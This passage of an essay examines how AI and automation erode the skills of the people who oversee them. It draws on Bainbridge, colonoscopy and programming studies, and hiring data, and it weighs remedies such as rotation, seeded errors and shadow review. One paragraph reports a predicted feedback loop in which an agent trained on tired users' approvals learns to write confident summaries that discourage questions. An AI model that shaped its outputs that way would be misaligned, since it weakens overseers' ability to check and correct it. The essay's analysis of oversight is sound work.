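2. Taking over requires more skill than normal running, because the process is already behaving strangely.
3. People keep such skills only by using them and seeing the results, and automation removes most of their chances to do so.
4. Meanwhile they have to watch a system that seldom fails, which even a motivated person can't do effectively for more than about half an hour.
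5. So the better the automation works, the less prepared people are when it fails.

Obvious fixes don't work well. Operators who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and people forget classroom lessons they don't practice. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would not have. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

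Only some of this applies to offices. A plant operator may have seconds to act, while the HR manager has until the letters go out. A reviewer with 50 files a day also has steady work, unlike an operator watching a dial that never moves. The third claim matters most here, but how far it applies depends on whether reviewing gives people enough practice to maintain their skills.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, at least with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate work stop gathering evidence and weighing alternatives, which is how they learned to judge such work. They also fear a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on users' approval, and a tired user tends to approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. An agent trained on those approvals would learn to write confident summaries that discourage questions.

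The loop in which overseers lose the skills they need is a prediction, and much of the evidence cited for it comes from people who used AI, for instance to write essays, rather than supervised it. This prediction fits a reviewer who mostly clicks "approve" much better than one who goes back to the original records, because checking the records still exercises her judgement.

### Did endoscopists lose their skill?

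The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then used it or not depending on the appointment date.

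The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way.

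In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
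|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Norway, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If it is temporary, the Polish doctors had probably lost a habit of close attention rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma. But a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, found no decline in unaided detection even while AI remained in use. That study lasted three years, so the doctors may have improved for other reasons.

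In earlier trials, AI raised detection by about 8 points on average, yet the Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it before, although this difference could be due to chance. Either they lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, or something else had changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to treat more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after, so the doctors may have hurried. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long each inspection took.

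The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The group had also gained well over a year of experience by then, which could hide a loss of skill. Across the studies, a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors looks possible but unproven.

### Never learning in the first place

When a new doctor never learns a skill, she and her employer may not notice that it is missing, because she has no earlier results to compare with her current ones. An experienced doctor who gets worse can make that comparison, and practice may bring back a skill she once had.

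Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers, most with several years' experience, to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

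The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to check AI-written code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how those programmers learned.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four participants who had it write everything averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have learned more anyway. The session lasted about an hour, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a year on the job. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than chat assistants, because someone using an agent doesn't even have to think about how to phrase questions.

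In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help was cheaper. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces, points out that two programmers can produce identical work with AI even if only one has learned anything. A test without AI can tell them apart, so employers could use one to choose reviewers.

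The evidence from working programmers is more mixed. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), they reported that with AI they less often stepped through code to find a fault, read documentation or talked problems through with colleagues, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs, and solving hard problems independently, about as often as before.

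Nobody knows how widespread this loss of skill is across the economy. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work show how people apply the skills they have, but not whether they are learning new ones, and that the experiments that measure learning are small. It doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

### Where the next reviewers come from

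A partner at the consultancy KPMG India, writing in Business Today, observes that credit analysts and claims specialists built their judgement by doing junior work, making mistakes and being corrected. Employers often automate this work first. They then need experienced people to check the AI, but have removed the jobs in which people gained that experience.

Recent American figures fit this account. A November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued (reported in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The shortfall came mostly from companies not hiring people rather than laying workers off. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

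The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap, since interest rates rose and companies had hired unusually heavily during the pandemic. The size of the gap also depends on which past trend is used to estimate it. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the 2015 to 2019 growth trend for a similar group of industries and finds about twice as many missing jobs.

Employers may know they need junior staff and still not hire them. In Express Employment Professionals' *New Express Survey* (2026), 79% of hiring managers called entry-level jobs essential or very important for developing talent at their companies, while 60% said it was more efficient to use AI for entry-level tasks than to hire and train someone. If both figures cover all respondents, at least 39% hold both views. The two views are compatible because a company that trains a junior employee pays the full cost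 and may lose her to a competitor. Express is a staffing firm, so it has an interest in entry-level jobs.

The delay makes the problem easy to miss. An insurer might have 20 reviewers, two of whom leave each January. Two juniors who joined five years earlier replace them. If the insurer stops hiring juniors from 2027, nothing seems wrong until January 2032, when no juniors are ready to replace the two reviewers who leave. Even if it starts hiring again that month, it will have only 10 reviewers by the end of 2036, because the new juniors won't be ready until 2037. It could recruit from competitors, unless they also stopped hiring juniors, or it might need fewer reviewers by then.

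Recruiting can't replace workforce context, though. A claims specialist from another company brings domain context, but she doesn't know which team is short of staff or whose figures look bad because he trains the newcomers. When the call centre cuts its supervisors, it also loses the people who could have told HR about a transfer. An exit interview would recover only what a departing supervisor thinks to mention. This knowledge also goes out of date in people who stay. An HR manager who last took calls five years ago knows the call centre as it was then.

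### What might keep the skills alive

The most direct remedy is regular unaided work. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, and Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to keep doing the underlying task without AI. But the Polish doctors were doing 47% of their procedures without AI when their detection rate fell. If that fall was a real loss of skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. The case for unaided work is stronger for beginners, since the programmers who worked alone did learn more. Simulated cases can supplement real ones, but as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so simulations should teach general strategies.

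**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The Norwegian results are compatible with the idea that time away from AI restores attention, but the study didn't test this. Rotation could do more for workforce context. An HR manager who spent one week a year on the complaints line would learn firsthand that its calls take longer.

**Seeded errors** are a good way to measure whether a reviewer is still alert, as Anthropic's test of permission prompts showed, but it is less clear that they keep her alert. Measuring her catch rate reliably also takes time. If her true rate is 60% and her employer plants 20 errors a month, she will usually catch between 8 and 16, so one bad month means little. After a year and 240 planted errors, the estimate is accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

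Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators awake, because the operators would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry a milder version of that risk, since a reviewer who sees too many may start rejecting correct outputs. Mitchell and colleagues add that the results could be used for workplace surveillance. The KPMG partner's advice to use such measurements for support, not punishment, seems sensible, though a manager may find it hard to ignore a low score at appraisal time.

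In **shadow review**, a trainee examines the same cases as an experienced reviewer and compares her conclusions with the reviewer's. This addresses the problem of people never acquiring the skills, and it provides the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential. I found no trial of it for AI oversight. The experiments on learning suggest that the trainee should commit to an answer before she sees the AI's or the reviewer's. Shadow review is expensive because two people spend time on one decision, but the old way of training juniors was expensive too.

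The KPMG partner also wants companies to make reviewing a recognised job, with credentials and a path to promotion. Mitchell and colleagues would remove output targets that discourage careful checking. Both proposals could attract better people, but neither source offers evidence that reviewers would catch more errors. Making reviewing a full-time career is also risky. Bainbridge thought pure monitoring was among the worst types of job, very boring but very responsible, with no opportunity to maintain the skills it requires. A career reviewer should therefore spend part of her time doing the work she reviews.

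### When a skill can safely lapse

Losing some skills matters little. Few accountants could still add long columns of figures quickly by hand, and few employers would pay them to practise. If AI becomes reliable enough, the same might be true of many of the skills reviewers now use.

If the insurer's 20 reviewers each spent half a day a week working without the AI, the practice would cost the equivalent of two full-time salaries, say $120,000 a year. If a missed error costs $10,000, the practice pays for itself only by preventing at least 12 a year, which is impossible if the AI makes only five. It could easily be worth the money if a single error could kill someone, so Bainbridge's final irony applies more to nuclear reactors than to expenses forms.

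But low error rates aren't enough to justify giving up a skill. The employer must also be able to confirm those rates without it. Payroll errors tend to come to light when employees complain, while a missed adenoma may stay hidden for years. The work must also be able to stop safely, or continue by some other means, if the AI breaks down. And the AI's errors must not all come at once, because one faulty update could produce more bad decisions in a day than the few remaining experts could correct in a month.

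Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better AI will make oversight unnecessary, partly because people want conflicting things from the same system. Their case seems stronger for some kinds of knowledge than for others. People may one day be able to give up skills such as reading a scan or checking a calculation. But workforce context consists largely of facts about a workplace that keeps changing. However reliable the call centre's software becomes, someone still has to find out who moved to the complaints line last month, or make sure that the software gets that information.
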